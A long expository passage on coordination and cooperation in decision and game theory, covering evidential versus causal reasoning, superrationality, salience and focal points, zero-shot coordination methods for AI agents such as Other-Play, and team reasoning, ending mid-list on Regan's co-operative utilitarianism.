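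Certain mutual cooperation is another, worth 2 to each player. Here defection has probability zero, so the probability of the other player's choice given that Ann defects is undefined. The definition therefore uses a limit. Suppose there is a small probability that both defect, and that otherwise both cooperate. Cooperating is then worth 2 and defecting 1, and these values stay the same as the probability approaches zero.

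Aumann's *correlated equilibria* also let the players' acts be correlated, typically through a signal such as a traffic light. A player whose signal points to *a* asks whether *b* would do better against what the other player probably does given that signal. She uses the same forecast, P(*s* | *a*), to evaluate both acts, whereas in Spohn's test the forecast changes with the act. Cooperation always fails Aumann's test in the dilemma, because defecting is better against any fixed forecast.

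The post *Entangled Equilibria and the Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* also generalizes Nash equilibrium to agents who reject CDT. In its model, twins cooperate because each believes the other is similar, and neither has to predict the other.

Allowing correlation adds equilibria, but every Nash equilibrium is still a dependency equilibrium, so mutual defection remains one in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Low–Low remains one in Hi-Lo. Spohn's concept shows how two cooperators could both be rational, but a player deciding what to do can't infer from it that the other will cooperate.

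### The causal reply

After showing that the two problems are the same, Lewis concluded that one should take the thousand and defect, however alike the prisoners are and however sure they are of deciding alike. He granted that people who cooperate with like-minded partners will probably find that their partners cooperated too. But he argued that my partner will cooperate or not regardless of what I do, and either way I end up a thousand dollars better off by defecting. My cooperating would be evidence that I will get the million, but it would not help cause that. Leslie, who thought he could kill a distant bird by throwing a stone here, found some of Lewis's own points overwhelming and complained that Lewis didn't yield to them.

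Causal decision theorists often support this reply with medical examples. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* discusses one from Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which people with a certain gene tend to chew gum and also tend to die of throat abscesses. Abscesses kill 89 per cent of chewers and 99 per cent of non-chewers who have the gene, and 8 per cent of chewers and 11 per cent of non-chewers who don't. Chewing is bad news because it suggests that a person has the gene, but it lowers the risk of death whether or not she has it. Someone who gave up gum to get better news about her genes would only raise her own risk. If that is foolish, cooperating to get good news about the other prisoner looks foolish too.

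Oesterheld has two answers. The first is that the correlations differ in kind. The gene causes the chewing, whereas two copies agree because the same reasoning gives the same result in both. A decision theory can count the second kind of correlation and ignore the first, and several do. The second answer is that EDT may recommend chewing anyway. The gene presumably works by making people want gum. A woman who applies EDT to the published study is deciding for a reason the people in the study didn't have, so her decision is little evidence about her genes.

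The second answer has a drawback. If my chewing is no longer evidence about my genes once I know my reasons for chewing, then my cooperating may no longer be much evidence about other people once I know my reasons for cooperating. This doesn't affect exact copies, because they share every step of the reasoning, including the last, but it may affect people who merely resemble each other.

Evidential decision theorists also point out that two of them in Lewis's dilemma, if they are enough alike, will probably leave with a million dollars each, while two causal decision theorists will leave with a thousand each. Causal decision theorists usually reply, as they first did about Newcomb's problem, that the poorer agents had worse opportunities and made the best of them. This reply is less comforting in the dilemma, where each agent had a worse opportunity because the other followed the same theory.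 Still, neither could have done better by changing only her own act.

### Cooperation across a multiverse

Most people are not copies of each other, and Oesterheld doubts that superrationality has much application on Earth. People usually have other information about each other, and it can outweigh the evidence their own choices give them about what others will choose.

Oesterheld illustrates this with a game in which 20 people each either give every other player $2 or take $5 for themselves. One player is about to post a card saying that she will cooperate when the postal worker, whose predictions are nearly perfect, tells her that 18 of the other 19 will defect. Her own choice now tells her almost nothing more about what the others will do, so she has lost her reason to cooperate. The other players have had similar news, which is why most of them defect and the prediction comes true. They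 would all have done better without this knowledge, which Oesterheld sums up as "lack of knowledge is evidential power". He adds that they could protect themselves by committing to cooperate before they heard any prediction, and that this is a reason to adopt an updateless decision theory.

Agents in distant parts of a very large universe get no such predictions about each other, so he thinks superrationality matters most there. Take someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world with hardly any left. She can reduce it a little further, which is worth 1 by her own values, or she can build a society full of art, science and happy lives, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere who care about such things. An art lover elsewhere may live in a world with plenty of art and a great deal of suffering that would be easy to relieve. If the two think alike, the first agent's generosity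 is evidence that the art lover is generous too, and each gains far more than she gives up. As with the trees that Ann and her copy planted, the gains depend on each caring about what happens in the other's world.

The argument's weak point is how strongly the decisions of such different agents are correlated. Oesterheld's main answer is that there are so many agents that weak correlations are enough. Suppose 99.99 per cent of them have no correlation with me, and the remaining billion are each 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate if I do. Then if I cooperate, I should expect 10 million more of them to cooperate. He denies that this is a gamble on a tiny chance of a huge reward, because if the billion decide mostly independently of each other, many more will very likely cooperate.

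The arithmetic is right, but the 1 per cent is only an illustration. If the true figure were one in a billion, I would expect only one extra cooperator if I cooperated. Oesterheld acknowledges that there is no agreed method for working out such correlations. We can't work them out from the size of the universe.

Someone might also object that my decisions are correlated only with those of near-copies, who want the same things as I do and so have nothing to trade. Oesterheld replies that agents with the same decision theory can have almost any values. That is true, but sharing a theory doesn't guarantee correlated decisions. Two evidential decision theorists who estimate probabilities in different ways could decide quite differently about whether to cooperate.

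He has a stronger answer to the worry that some agents' decisions might be *negatively* correlated with mine, so that my cooperating makes them more likely to defect. Negative correlation can't be the general rule, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same. More generally, if we score cooperation as 1 and defection as 0, the average covariance between pairs among *n* agents can be as high as 1/4 but can't fall below −1/(4(*n* − 1)), which is close to zero when *n* is large. This gives some reason not to fear negative correlations, though the average could still be zero. Even agents with strong positive correlations would still have to settle on the same compromise between their values.

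### Two trials in *Scientific American*

In 1983 Hofstadter tried out superrationality on twenty friends. He sent them all the same letter, asking each to choose once whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice would apply against each of the other nineteen. In each pairing, two cooperators would get $3 each, two defectors would get $1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator would get $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Everyone would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected. He told them not to consult each other and asked for their reasons.

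Hofstadter expected a majority to cooperate. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so the defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15. Sidney Nagel said he had lost sleep over it and had wanted to cooperate, but couldn't justify it because his choice wouldn't affect anyone else's. Robert Axelrod, known for showing how well cooperation does when the game is repeated, saw no reason to cooperate in a single round. Some cooperators had what Hofstadter thought were the wrong reasons. The philosopher Dan Dennett said he would rather be swindled into buying the Brooklyn Bridge than be the swindler. Charles Brenner didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector, and another man tossed a coin.

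Scott Buresh came closest to the reasoning Hofstadter wanted. He noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, assumed he was typical, and accurately predicted that six or seven people would cooperate. He then worked out that he would make more money against such a group by defecting, so he defected. He had treated his own inclinations as evidence about what the others would do, but had not treated his final decision as evidence in the same way.

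With these payoffs, EDT recommends cooperating only if the probability of a match is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Two players picked at random from the twenty had about a 56 per cent chance of having made the same choice. An evidential decision theorist who expected to match the others that often, whichever move she made, should also have defected. Superrationality is a claim about people who all reason in the same way and know it, so the result doesn't refute it. In his letter, Hofstadter had described his friends as about equally bright, and he later wished he had also stressed their rationality. But the trial suggests that bright people who know they are playing against other bright people mostly don't reason superrationally.

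Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf, a mathematician, responded with a twenty-player stag hunt, which is a harder problem for superrationality because nobody in it has anything to gain by exploiting the others. The players sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if even one person does, those who held back get nothing. Hofstadter thought it obvious that he shouldn't push, while Wolf said he would push even if the others were all logicians. If the other nineteen decide independently, holding back pays more on average only if each of them is at least 89 per cent likely to hold back.

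Hofstadter saw that similarity makes this worse. A player who has a slight doubt realizes that the others probably have it too. That is a much better reason to push the button than her original doubt, and the others can reason the same way. Correlation can therefore spread doubt through a group as readily as confidence. Hofstadter called this "reverberant doubt" and thought that cleverer players would succumb to it faster.

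Hofstadter's second trial was the Luring Lottery, open to anyone who sent in a postcard. Entrants could claim as many entries as they liked by writing a number on the card, and the prize was a million dollars divided by the total number of entries. Hofstadter had already explained in the same column how superrational players would handle the Platonia dilemma, an imaginary contest that pays out only if exactly one person enters. Each player should roll a die and enter only if a chosen side comes up. For the lottery, he guessed that about 10,000 readers had thought seriously about the problem. Each of them should then have rolled a 6,667-sided die and sent in one entry if a particular side came up. The expected prize would have been nearly $520,000.

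More than 2,000 people replied. Of these, 1,133 asked for one entry, and many of them congratulated themselves on cooperating, though by Hofstadter's reckoning nearly all the true cooperators had rolled their dice and stayed out. Nine people wrote a googol (1 followed by a hundred zeros) and fourteen wrote a googolplex (1 followed by a googol of zeros). Others defined numbers so large that Hofstadter couldn't tell which was the largest. The prize was practically zero, so the magazine had risked little, as he had expected.

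### Do voters already coordinate this way?

Jermyn, in *Humans do acausal coordination all the time*, claims that people commonly reason this way. One vote almost never decides an election, and people who stay home for that reason are usually told that democracy would collapse if everyone thought like them. Jermyn interprets this as an argument from correlation: if I vote, people like me tend to vote too, and there are enough of them to matter, so I should vote. He says the same of recycling. Hardly anyone volunteers to pay extra tax, although one could make a similar argument for it. He guesses that because almost nobody does it, a person considering it can't cite a large group of similar people whose choices are correlated with hers.

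*Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* makes the case for voting in more detail. In its example, Daisy is a much better candidate than Donald and has a better than 99 per cent chance of winning New Jersey. A supporter there has little causal reason to give up a couple of hours' work to vote for her. But the supporter's decision may be correlated with those of similar people in states where the race is close, in which case Daisy is more likely to win the country given that the supporter votes. Whatever brings out Daisy's supporters might also bring out Donald's, but the paper argues that the two effects are unlikely to cancel exactly. It also accepts the odd consequence that an undecided voter who finds that she always votes for the loser should vote for Donald.

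The paper's evidence for these correlations is largely that people of the same background tend to vote alike. But the supporter in New Jersey knows her own age, education and party before she decides. EDT gives her a reason to vote only if she can learn something about the others from her decision that she couldn't learn from those facts, and demographic patterns can't show that she can. The paper also cites evidence that people predict a group's behaviour more accurately after being asked what they would do themselves. This evidence is more relevant, but people may again be learning from their inclinations rather than their decisions, as Buresh did.

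Some readers of Jermyn's post replied that the paths are causal, because turnout figures are public and future voters can see how many people take voting seriously. Jermyn answered that he has no idea how much his town recycles, and that a single vote hardly changes what anyone can learn from the turnout figure. Another reader observed that altruists in a closely fought state may have good causal reasons to vote, because everyone else benefits so much if their vote decides the result.

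Another reader replied that the reasoning doesn't influence voters at all. In this reader's view, the slogan refers to "everyone" when an argument from correlation should refer to people who think like the speaker, and those who use it would vote anyway out of loyalty or a sense of who they are. The reader had a simpler explanation of the tax case: "Voting is normal, paying extra taxes isn't". A participant in the discussion that followed proposed that coordination counts as acausal only if thinking about what would follow from choosing differently actually affected the choice. By that standard, two people who always vote out of habit aren't coordinating acausally.

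Some experimental evidence suggests that such thoughts can affect people's choices. Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, tested whether people choose acts that are signs of a good outcome without causing it. Unsigned student notes, Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, describe their voting experiment. Participants imagined supporting one of two parties, each with four million supporters, in a country with another four million independents. Some learned that the independents would decide the election, and others that it would depend on which party's supporters turned out in greater numbers. The second group was more willing to vote, and more inclined to think that their own decision would affect other supporters.

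This is evidence against the claim that the reasoning never influences anyone, though one objection in the notes is that people may not behave in a real election as they say they would in an imaginary one. It is also awkward for Jermyn, because if the participants believed that their votes would cause others to vote, they were making the mistake about causation that evidential decision theorists are often accused of and deny making. Quattrone and Tversky called this mistake the "voter's illusion".

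One commenter on Jermyn's post did claim to have deliberately reasoned this way. The commenter was deciding whether to vote for a small party in New Zealand, and thought that perhaps 30 per cent or more of its potential voters were deciding the same way. The commenter estimated that fewer people would support the party than at the previous election, so decided not to vote for it, and reported that the party's vote fell by about half.

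## The view that shared salience does the work

If Ann and Ben must each name heads or tails, neither best-reply reasoning nor correlated decisions give Ann a reason to prefer heads. Schelling thought she should use the words themselves to choose, and most of the people he asked said heads. A *label* is a name or feature of an option that doesn't affect the payoffs. An option is *salient* if it stands out, usually because of its label.

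Sugden discusses an example of Gauthier's that works the same way. In 1910, A is travelling from Leicester to London, and B has agreed to meet her train, which arrives at five past twelve. When it is too late to get in touch, both realize that two trains arrive at that time, a Midland Railway train at St Pancras and a Great Central train at Marylebone. Neither minds which station they meet at. Meeting is worth 5 to each of them, and missing each other is worth nothing.

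The payoffs are the same at both stations, so under a theory that used only the payoffs and gave one recommendation, A and B would have to choose at random and would meet half the time. But the Midland ran more trains and carried more passengers, and travellers of the time would probably have known it. This doesn't make either station better for A or B, but they are sure to meet if they both choose the busier one.

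### Why choose what stands out?

In Schelling's own account, as Sugden reconstructs it, each player looks for a clue. A thinks that she and B need a way to make their expectations converge, and that noticing the same thing would give them one. If she finds a clue and nothing else is as obvious, she uses it, without asking whether it is itself a good reason for anything. A husband and wife who lose each other in a department store might go to the lost and found as a joke, or to the place they would have agreed on if they had thought of it beforehand.

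In a variant of the trains problem, each traveller gets 1 for being at St Pancras while the other is at Marylebone. Schelling wrote that players of a game like this need "an excuse, if not a reason" for treating one meeting place as special, and the small difference in payoffs gives them one. It also makes St Pancras the better choice if the other traveller is more than 4/9 likely to go there, where before the threshold was 1/2. But someone who confidently expects the other to be at Marylebone should still go there, so the players are mainly using the extra payoff as a clue.

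In *Convention* (1969), Lewis emphasized precedent. In his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone exchange used to cut off local calls after three minutes. To reconnect, one person had to call back while the other waited, because if both called, they would find the line busy. The residents came to expect the original caller to call back. Lewis called this kind of regularity a *convention*. Everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, and wants to conform as long as they do, and all this is common knowledge. A past success makes one solution stand out, and each further success strengthens the expectation. Lewis suggested that the process may start because people tend to pick the salient option when they have no stronger reason for choosing, or because they expect each other to.

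Gauthier wanted to explain salience while letting rational players use only payoffs, so he had them redescribe their options. A traveller choosing between two railways now chooses whether to seek the salient one or to ignore salience and pick at random.

| | B seeks | B picks at random |
|---|---|---|
| **A seeks** | 5, 5 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| **A picks at random** | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, 2.5 |

Both players now do better if they both seek than in any other outcome, so Gauthier's Principle of Coordination applies. Seeking is also never worse than picking at random, whatever the other traveller does. But this is only because the table leaves out the option of setting out for Marylebone on purpose, which is the best reply to someone else who does so. Sugden also points out that Gauthier's players must still pick out the same feature as salient, so they reach Schelling's conclusion by a longer route.

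He nevertheless credits Gauthier with the important idea that a pure coordination game under one description can be Hi-Lo under another. Michael Bacharach later developed this idea with a game in which two players see the same picture of nine triangles and a circle. Each marks one shape, and they win if they mark the same one. A player who can't tell the triangles apart can pick a shape at random, pick a triangle at random, or choose the circle. If both players do the same, their chances of matching are 1/10, 1/9 and 1 respectively. The circle is the best plan for the pair, but picking a triangle is still the best reply to a partner who does that, so the Hi-Lo problem remains.

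Behavioural economists have a less demanding explanation. In *cognitive hierarchy* models, some players choose without thinking about anyone else, and the others choose the best reply to players who think less far ahead than they do. Suppose the unthinking players say heads 55 per cent of the time because it comes to mind first. That slight bias is enough to settle what everyone else should do, since heads is the best reply both to the unthinking players and to any mixture of them and the players who reply to them.

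### Gilbert's objection

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert argued in *Rationality, Coordination, and Convention* (1990) that theorists had overestimated what rationality alone can achieve in these games. If A and B know only that they are both rational and that the Midland stands out, neither can infer what the other will do. They still face the same regress, even though they now have one more piece of common knowledge.

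Gilbert thought a precedent was no better. If A and B met at St Pancras last year, A has a reason to go there again only if B will treat that meeting as a guide. She suggested that people may need something like the commitments that agreements create, and that social conventions could serve this purpose if they are principles people accept as a group.

Lewis and the cognitive hierarchy theorists can accept most of this. On their accounts, somebody tends to choose the salient option without having reasoned their way to it, and everyone who knows this has an ordinary reason to choose it too, since it is the best reply. This explains how people manage to meet. They also have to concede Gilbert's point, because agents who knew only that the others were rational would have no such tendency to rely on.

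Schelling would not have made this concession. He thought people who follow a theory of rational play should do at least as well as they would without it, and a theory on which A and B should toss coins fails that test. Sugden finds three claims in Schelling's defence of salience. The first is that choosing the salient option works well for each person, given how others in fact choose. The second is that it works better the more people do it, so publishing the advice to choose it doesn't undermine the advice. The third is that everyone does better if everyone follows the advice than if nobody does.

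These claims are plausible, and they are enough for someone who wants advice about meeting people. But the first depends on how people already behave. It would be false of agents who had no tendency to choose what stands out, and Gilbert's objection was about what such agents could work out for themselves. Her objection therefore defeats the claim that salience gives every rational agent a reason, but not the claim that it gives one to Ann, who knows how people tend to choose.

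Even on this view, both players must notice the same thing, and a precedent can suggest more than one rule. If Ann called back after the first interruption and Ben after the second, they could expect the next call from whoever rang first, whoever called back last time, or whoever's turn it is.

### Options that nobody can tell apart

Removing the labels shows how much players rely on them to coordinate. Suppose Ann and Ben each face *n* indistinguishable levers and win if they pull the same one. Each could number the levers, but neither knows how the other's numbers correspond to their own.

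Let Ann pull the lever she has numbered *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, and let Ben pull the one he has numbered *j* with probability *q*ⱼ. Any lever of Ann's is equally likely to be any of Ben's, so each pair of numbers refers to the same lever with probability 1/*n*. Their chance of a match is

$$\sum_i \sum_j p_i\, q_j\, \frac{1}{n} = \frac{1}{n}$$

because each set of probabilities adds up to 1. No strategy does better or worse. Even if Ann thinks Ben may be trying to avoid her, she can guarantee 1/*n* by choosing at random, and no more than that, since any other strategy gives some lever a probability below 1/*n* and Ben might pull that one. Two copies of Ann would face the same limit if each had numbered the levers differently.

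The economists Vincent Crawford and Hans Haller made this idea precise in 1990 by asking which strategies players could follow without a common language for their options. They called these strategies *attainable*. A player with an attainable strategy gives equal probabilities to options she cannot distinguish, and players in identical positions follow the same strategy. In a single round with *n* identical levers, the only attainable strategy is to pull one at random.

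If two players play repeatedly and can see what happened, they can use the history to tell the levers apart. With two levers, they can choose at random until they match and then keep pulling the lever that worked, which gives them a 3/4 chance of matching by the second round. They do better with three levers. If they miss in the first round, exactly one lever remains that neither has pulled, so they can both pull it and be certain to match in the second.

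### What reason can solve by itself

Players can still coordinate without labels if the structure of the game makes some option different from the rest. Goranko, Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2017), in *Rational coordination with no communication or conventions*, studied the limits of this. In their games everyone wins or everyone loses, and players know the structure of the game but share no customs. A player may use any rule that ignores the names of the options and of the players, and a principle solves a game if players who follow it are certain to win.

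In one of their examples, three robbers want a cake from a bakery. Casper has a crowbar, Jesper a ladder and Jonathan a lantern. They can get the cake through the front door with the crowbar and the ladder, or through the dark basement with the lantern and the ladder. A policeman scatters them before they have agreed on a plan. Casper's crowbar is no use in the basement, so he does at least as well at the front door whatever the others do. For the same reason, Jonathan should go to the basement. Jesper can then bring the ladder to either place, and they get the cake without any convention.

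Other games require players to rely on each other's reasoning. Suppose Ann's first option wins only against Ben's first, her second wins against his first and second, and her third wins against his second and third. Her first option is never better than her second and sometimes worse. The same is true of Ben's third option compared with his second. If both discard these options and know that the other has done so, each player's second option is certain to win. Goranko and colleagues leave open whether repeated reasoning of this kind is purely rational.

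Symmetry can also help. Suppose Ann has three options and Ben has five. One of hers wins only with one of his, while each of her other two wins with a different pair of his remaining four. Both players can identify the one winning combination that is unlike the others, and they are certain to win if they both choose it. If they choose among the other options, they will win only half the time, even though each of Ann's wins in two ways, because nothing distinguishes her two options from each other or Ben's four from each other. The unique combination plays the same role as Bacharach's circle, although the players find it from the winning combinations alone.

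A game has no solution of this kind if players could turn every winning combination into a losing one by replacing their choices with others that have exactly the same place in the structure. The simplest such game is heads or tails without the words "heads" and "tails". Goranko and colleagues prove that a single rule can solve every other game in the class they study. Under this rule, players write out each game in every possible way as a string of zeros and ones and use the smallest string to pick a winning combination. The rule ignores names, as it should, but nobody would arrive at it by reason alone. It is a convention about structures because it works only if everyone has adopted it.

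They found no clear border between such conventions and reason. In one game, each player has three options, and they win if both choose the first or if neither does. A player who wants the most ways to win will avoid the first option, since each of the other two wins in two ways. A player who looks for the simplest solution will choose it, because it belongs to the only winning pair unlike any other. Both ideas are sensible, and the players win if they adopt the same one but lose if they adopt different ones. So at least one of the two is not a principle that every rational player must follow, and the authors suspect that neither is.

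### Agents that meet for the first time

Computer scientists face the same problem when they build programs that must work with unfamiliar partners. In *self-play*, a program learns a cooperative game by playing all the parts and adjusting its strategy to score higher. It can learn to play very well with copies of itself while relying on habits that no other program shares. For example, two robots trained separately might both learn to avoid collisions by swerving, one to the left and the other to the right.

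*Zero-shot coordination* is the problem of building agents that can coordinate with partners they have never met. Designers may agree on a general method of training but may not train their agents together. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, proposed a method in which the agent practises with a partner that uses the same strategy under a randomly chosen relabelling of the game. The agent looks for the strategy π with the highest average score:

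$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\; J\big(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\big)$$

Here *J* is the score, π¹ and π² are the strategy's instructions for the two players, and φ is a relabelling that leaves the rules and payoffs unchanged. An agent can't succeed on this test by relying on a label, because its partner may have a different one.

Their simplest example has ten levers, and the two players are paid only if they pull the same one. If every lever pays 1, they can expect only 0.1. If one lever pays 0.9 instead, players who still try for 1 have nine identical levers to choose from, so they can expect 1/9, or about 0.11. If both pull the odd lever, they get 0.9 for certain. More generally, when *n* − 1 levers pay 1 and the odd one pays *r*, the odd lever is the better choice for the pair if *r* is above 1/(*n* − 1). With ten levers, it is the better choice even at 0.12.

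An agent trained by self-play will never settle on the 0.9 lever, because it can always get 1 by choosing another lever with itself as partner. In the experiment, self-play agents scored 1 in training but failed with partners from other training runs, while Other-Play agents scored 0.9 both in training and with those partners.

Cognitive hierarchies fail here too. If a partner chooses among all ten levers at random, each full-paying lever is worth 0.1 and the odd one 0.09, so a player responding to that partner picks one of the nine, and so does a player responding to that player. Hu and colleagues had tried training agents on such models before they developed Other-Play, and none of those agents coordinated well with strangers.

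They then turned to Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players give each other hints about the colour or rank of cards and try to lay down five coloured stacks in the right order, for at most 25 points. Swapping the colours makes no difference to the game, so Other-Play trained each agent with partners for whom the colours were shuffled. The researchers trained twelve agents by each method, with three runs of each of four network designs, and compared how the agents scored when paired with themselves and with each other. SAD is an existing self-play method, and the extra task trains an agent to predict whether its cards are playable.

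| Training method | With itself | With agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with extra task and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores in the middle column barely differ, so they don't show how well the agents will do with strangers. One SAD agent hinted at a colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner understood the hint as an instruction to play the second. Other-Play removed such codes, and the best agent trained with it also did better with 20 people from a board game club, averaging 15.75 points compared with 9.15 for a self-play agent. But Other-Play didn't remove every private code. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and shuffling the colours doesn't affect that code because every colour has the same meaning.

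### Two ways to use a success

Hu and colleagues argued that Other-Play was the best method designers could agree on if their agents shared no labels. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) showed that this argument assumes that only one strategy gets the highest score under Other-Play, or at least that any strategies that tie for the highest score are compatible with each other.

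In their counterexample, two agents each pull one of two levers in each of two rounds. They earn 1 point if they match and lose 1 if they don't, and after the first round each sees what the other pulled. In the first round, neither can do better than choosing at random. If they match, they can both repeat their choice or both switch to the other lever. Two agents with the same plan are then sure to earn a point in the second round, so they average 0.5 over the game. But if one repeats and the other switches, they always mismatch in the second round after matching in the first, and they average −0.5. Other-Play learned the two plans about equally often, so agents from separate runs would gain nothing on average from the second round.

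With two levers, switching after a match picks out one lever just as exactly as repeating does. Three levers would avoid this tie, because switching would leave two to choose between and only the lever that worked would stand out. Lewis's appeal to precedent would favour repeating, and most people would probably agree, though nothing in the payoffs favours it.

Treutlein and colleagues repaired the method by adding a rule for breaking ties. Each designer trains several agents, scores their strategies with the same randomly generated function, and keeps the one with the highest score. They proved that the repaired method is optimal for agents without shared labels, and it worked in their two small experiments. But they thought it defeated the purpose of zero-shot coordination, which was meant to avoid arbitrary conventions such as a random function that everyone has adopted in advance. They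 proposed instead that designers should be able to agree on high-level ideas but not on details such as code or random seeds, and admitted that this distinction is vague. Goranko and colleagues had trouble drawing much the same distinction.

Designers who agree on an idea may still program it differently. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether this matters by writing 22 versions of Other-Play that differed in their details and training eight agents with each. They discarded half the versions because their agents played badly even with themselves. Among the rest, agents averaged 4.89 points with partners trained on the same version and 4.85 with partners trained on another, a difference well within the margin of error. This suggests that programming details matter little, though the test covered only one game and one team wrote all the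 versions. The tie between repeating and switching remains, since it arises even when two designers use identical code.

Hu and colleagues had to tell their agents which relabellings leave the game unchanged, whereas the agents in *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) discover symmetries for themselves and coordinate better as a result. Agents can also do well in Hanabi without Other-Play. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) describes an agent trained by self-play that scored about as well with partners from other training runs as with itself, in a comparison of three runs per method.

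*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) returns to something closer to Schelling's view. It argues that agents who have given up arbitrary conventions may still face several options that are alike, and then need something in the situation to coordinate on. It proposes that they use shared attention, coordinating on what they are both attending to.

### Labels that compete

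Language models have labels to use again, since they learn about a game from a description in words. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested models from several companies on small games and found that labels could help or hinder coordination. In one game, players had to pair the letters A and C with the numbers 1 and 2, and either pairing worked if both players used it. Most models independently paired A with 1 and C with 2 and got nearly perfect scores. An agent that ignored labels would have had to take a safer option with a lower payoff. But when the researchers changed the payoffs so that the opposite pairing was best, some models chose the pairing with the best payoff while others kept to alphabetical order, and they coordinated less well.

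The same conflict appeared in a lever game where one lever paid slightly more (1.01) and another had a big red arrow on it. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six of its runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff. The two models would have failed to coordinate with each other, even though each had found a focal point.

In another game, Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob must guess which. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal, or she can turn a light on or off without losing any points. The light is useful only if they agree on what it means. If Bob is equally likely to read it either way, guessing from it earns zero points on average, so Alice should give up the 5 points and they will keep the other 5. Gemini instead turned the light on for a cat, after noting that there was no inherent reason to prefer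 this code. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, treated the light as a natural signal for a dog. A model that relies on alphabetical order could also reverse its code if it read the rules in German, because *Hund* comes before *Katze*.

Hayler and colleagues had some success with a short text that every designer gives to its agents, instructing them to reject any plan that depends on a signal or a division of roles they could just as well reverse. With this text, the models consistently paid to show Bob the animal, and of two models tested on nine games, one failed less often in six and the other in five. But in games where the players could have developed a code as they played, the text led them to keep taking the safe option.

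## The view that agents should reason as a team

In Sugden's example, the coach kept telling the two footballers what they should do together, while player A kept asking what he should do himself, given what B would do. On the best-reply view, A's question is the right one. Defenders of *team reasoning* think the players should instead ask "what should we do?", the question the coach was answering. They hold that a member of a team can ask this and then do her own part in the answer.

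Gold and Sugden, in *Theories of Team Agency*, contrast team agency with the usual assumption in decision theory that only individuals are agents. Under that assumption a person can be altruistic, but she still acts on her own preferences and beliefs. They trace the idea of team agency back to Hodgson in 1967 and Regan in 1980. Sugden and Bacharach later developed the theory separately. According to Gold, in *Team Reasoning*, they wanted to make sense of games like Hi-Lo, where many people choose an apparently rational solution that orthodox game theory can neither explain nor predict.

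On Bacharach's definition, which the lecture notes *What Is Team Reasoning?* quote, a person reasons for her team if she works out the best feasible combination of acts for all its members and then does her part. In Hi-Lo, Ann would go through these steps:

1. She lists the joint plans open to her and Ben, which are both High, both Low and the two mismatches.
2. She ranks them by how good they are for the pair. Both High gives each player 2, both Low gives each 1, and a mismatch gives them nothing.
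3. She picks the best plan, both High.
4. She does her part in it by choosing High.

No step uses the probability that Ben will choose High, so the regress of expectations never starts. If Ann thinks Ben is reasoning the same way, she can conclude that he will choose High too, but this belief follows from the reasoning and is not a premise of it. The same steps lead both footballers to go right.

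Members of a team can have different roles. Colombo and Guala (2021), in *Rational Coordination Without Beliefs*, give the example of a couple who must collect their children from nursery and buy dinner but can't phone each other. The woman's office is nearer the shop and the man's is nearer the nursery, so the best plan is for her to shop while he fetches the children.

Bacharach's team reasoner thinks of the group as a single agent with its own goal. In Sugden's recent, weaker version, the players look for a plan that benefits each of them compared with some benchmark, but it needn't be the best plan. Colombo and Guala infer that team reasoning could lead even to Low–Low. If they are right, only Bacharach's version selects High.

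### A different question, with no claim about influence

Team reasoning closely resembles superrationality. In both, players compare outcomes that none of them can bring about alone, and they cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. But Hofstadter's superrational player still asks which act is best for her, and she ignores outcomes in which the players choose differently because she assumes that the others will choose as she does. A team reasoner considers those outcomes and rejects them as bad plans. She needn't think that her choice has any bearing on her partner's, causal or acausal.

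The difference matters when Ann already knows what Ben will do. Suppose the dilemma's payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and she is certain that he will cooperate, so her own decision gives her no further evidence about him. Cooperating is worth 2 to her and defecting is worth 3, so CDT and EDT both recommend defecting. A team reasoner who adds up the pair's payoffs would still cooperate, because mutual cooperation gives them 4 in total and her defecting would give them 3. She has the same beliefs about influence as a causal decision theorist, but she doesn't choose by comparing her own two acts.

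In *Newcomb's Problem, Prisoners' Dilemma, and Collective Action* (1991), the philosopher Susan Hurley used collective action to explain why cooperating in the dilemma appeals to people. She noticed that evidential reasoning applies equally well to many cases where few people find its advice attractive. In the chewing-gum case, for example, hardly anyone feels drawn to give up gum just to get good news about her genes. On Hurley's account, the prisoners differ from the chewer because they can together cause an outcome they both prefer, whereas a woman and her gene can't act together to achieve anything. Hurley suggested that people who want to take one box in Newcomb's problem may be assuming, naturally but wrongly, that they and the predictor can act together in this way.

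Hurley's argument tries to explain an intuition. Oesterheld's reply to the gum case offers a rival explanation, which is that copies make the same choice because they reason alike, whereas a gene doesn't reason. Hi-Lo gives Hurley some support, because most people find High obvious, apparently without first asking how closely the other player's thinking resembles their own.

### Regan's co-operators

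Whiff shouldn't push if Poof is certain not to, so a team reasoner needs to know who is in the team. Regan built this into the theory he proposed, *co-operative utilitarianism*, which has roughly five steps:

1. Be ready to do your part in the best plan for the co-operators, whoever they turn out to be.
2. Identify the others who are also willing, who understand the situation, and who correctly identify the co-operators in their turn.
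3. Find out what everyone else is doing or is disposed to do.
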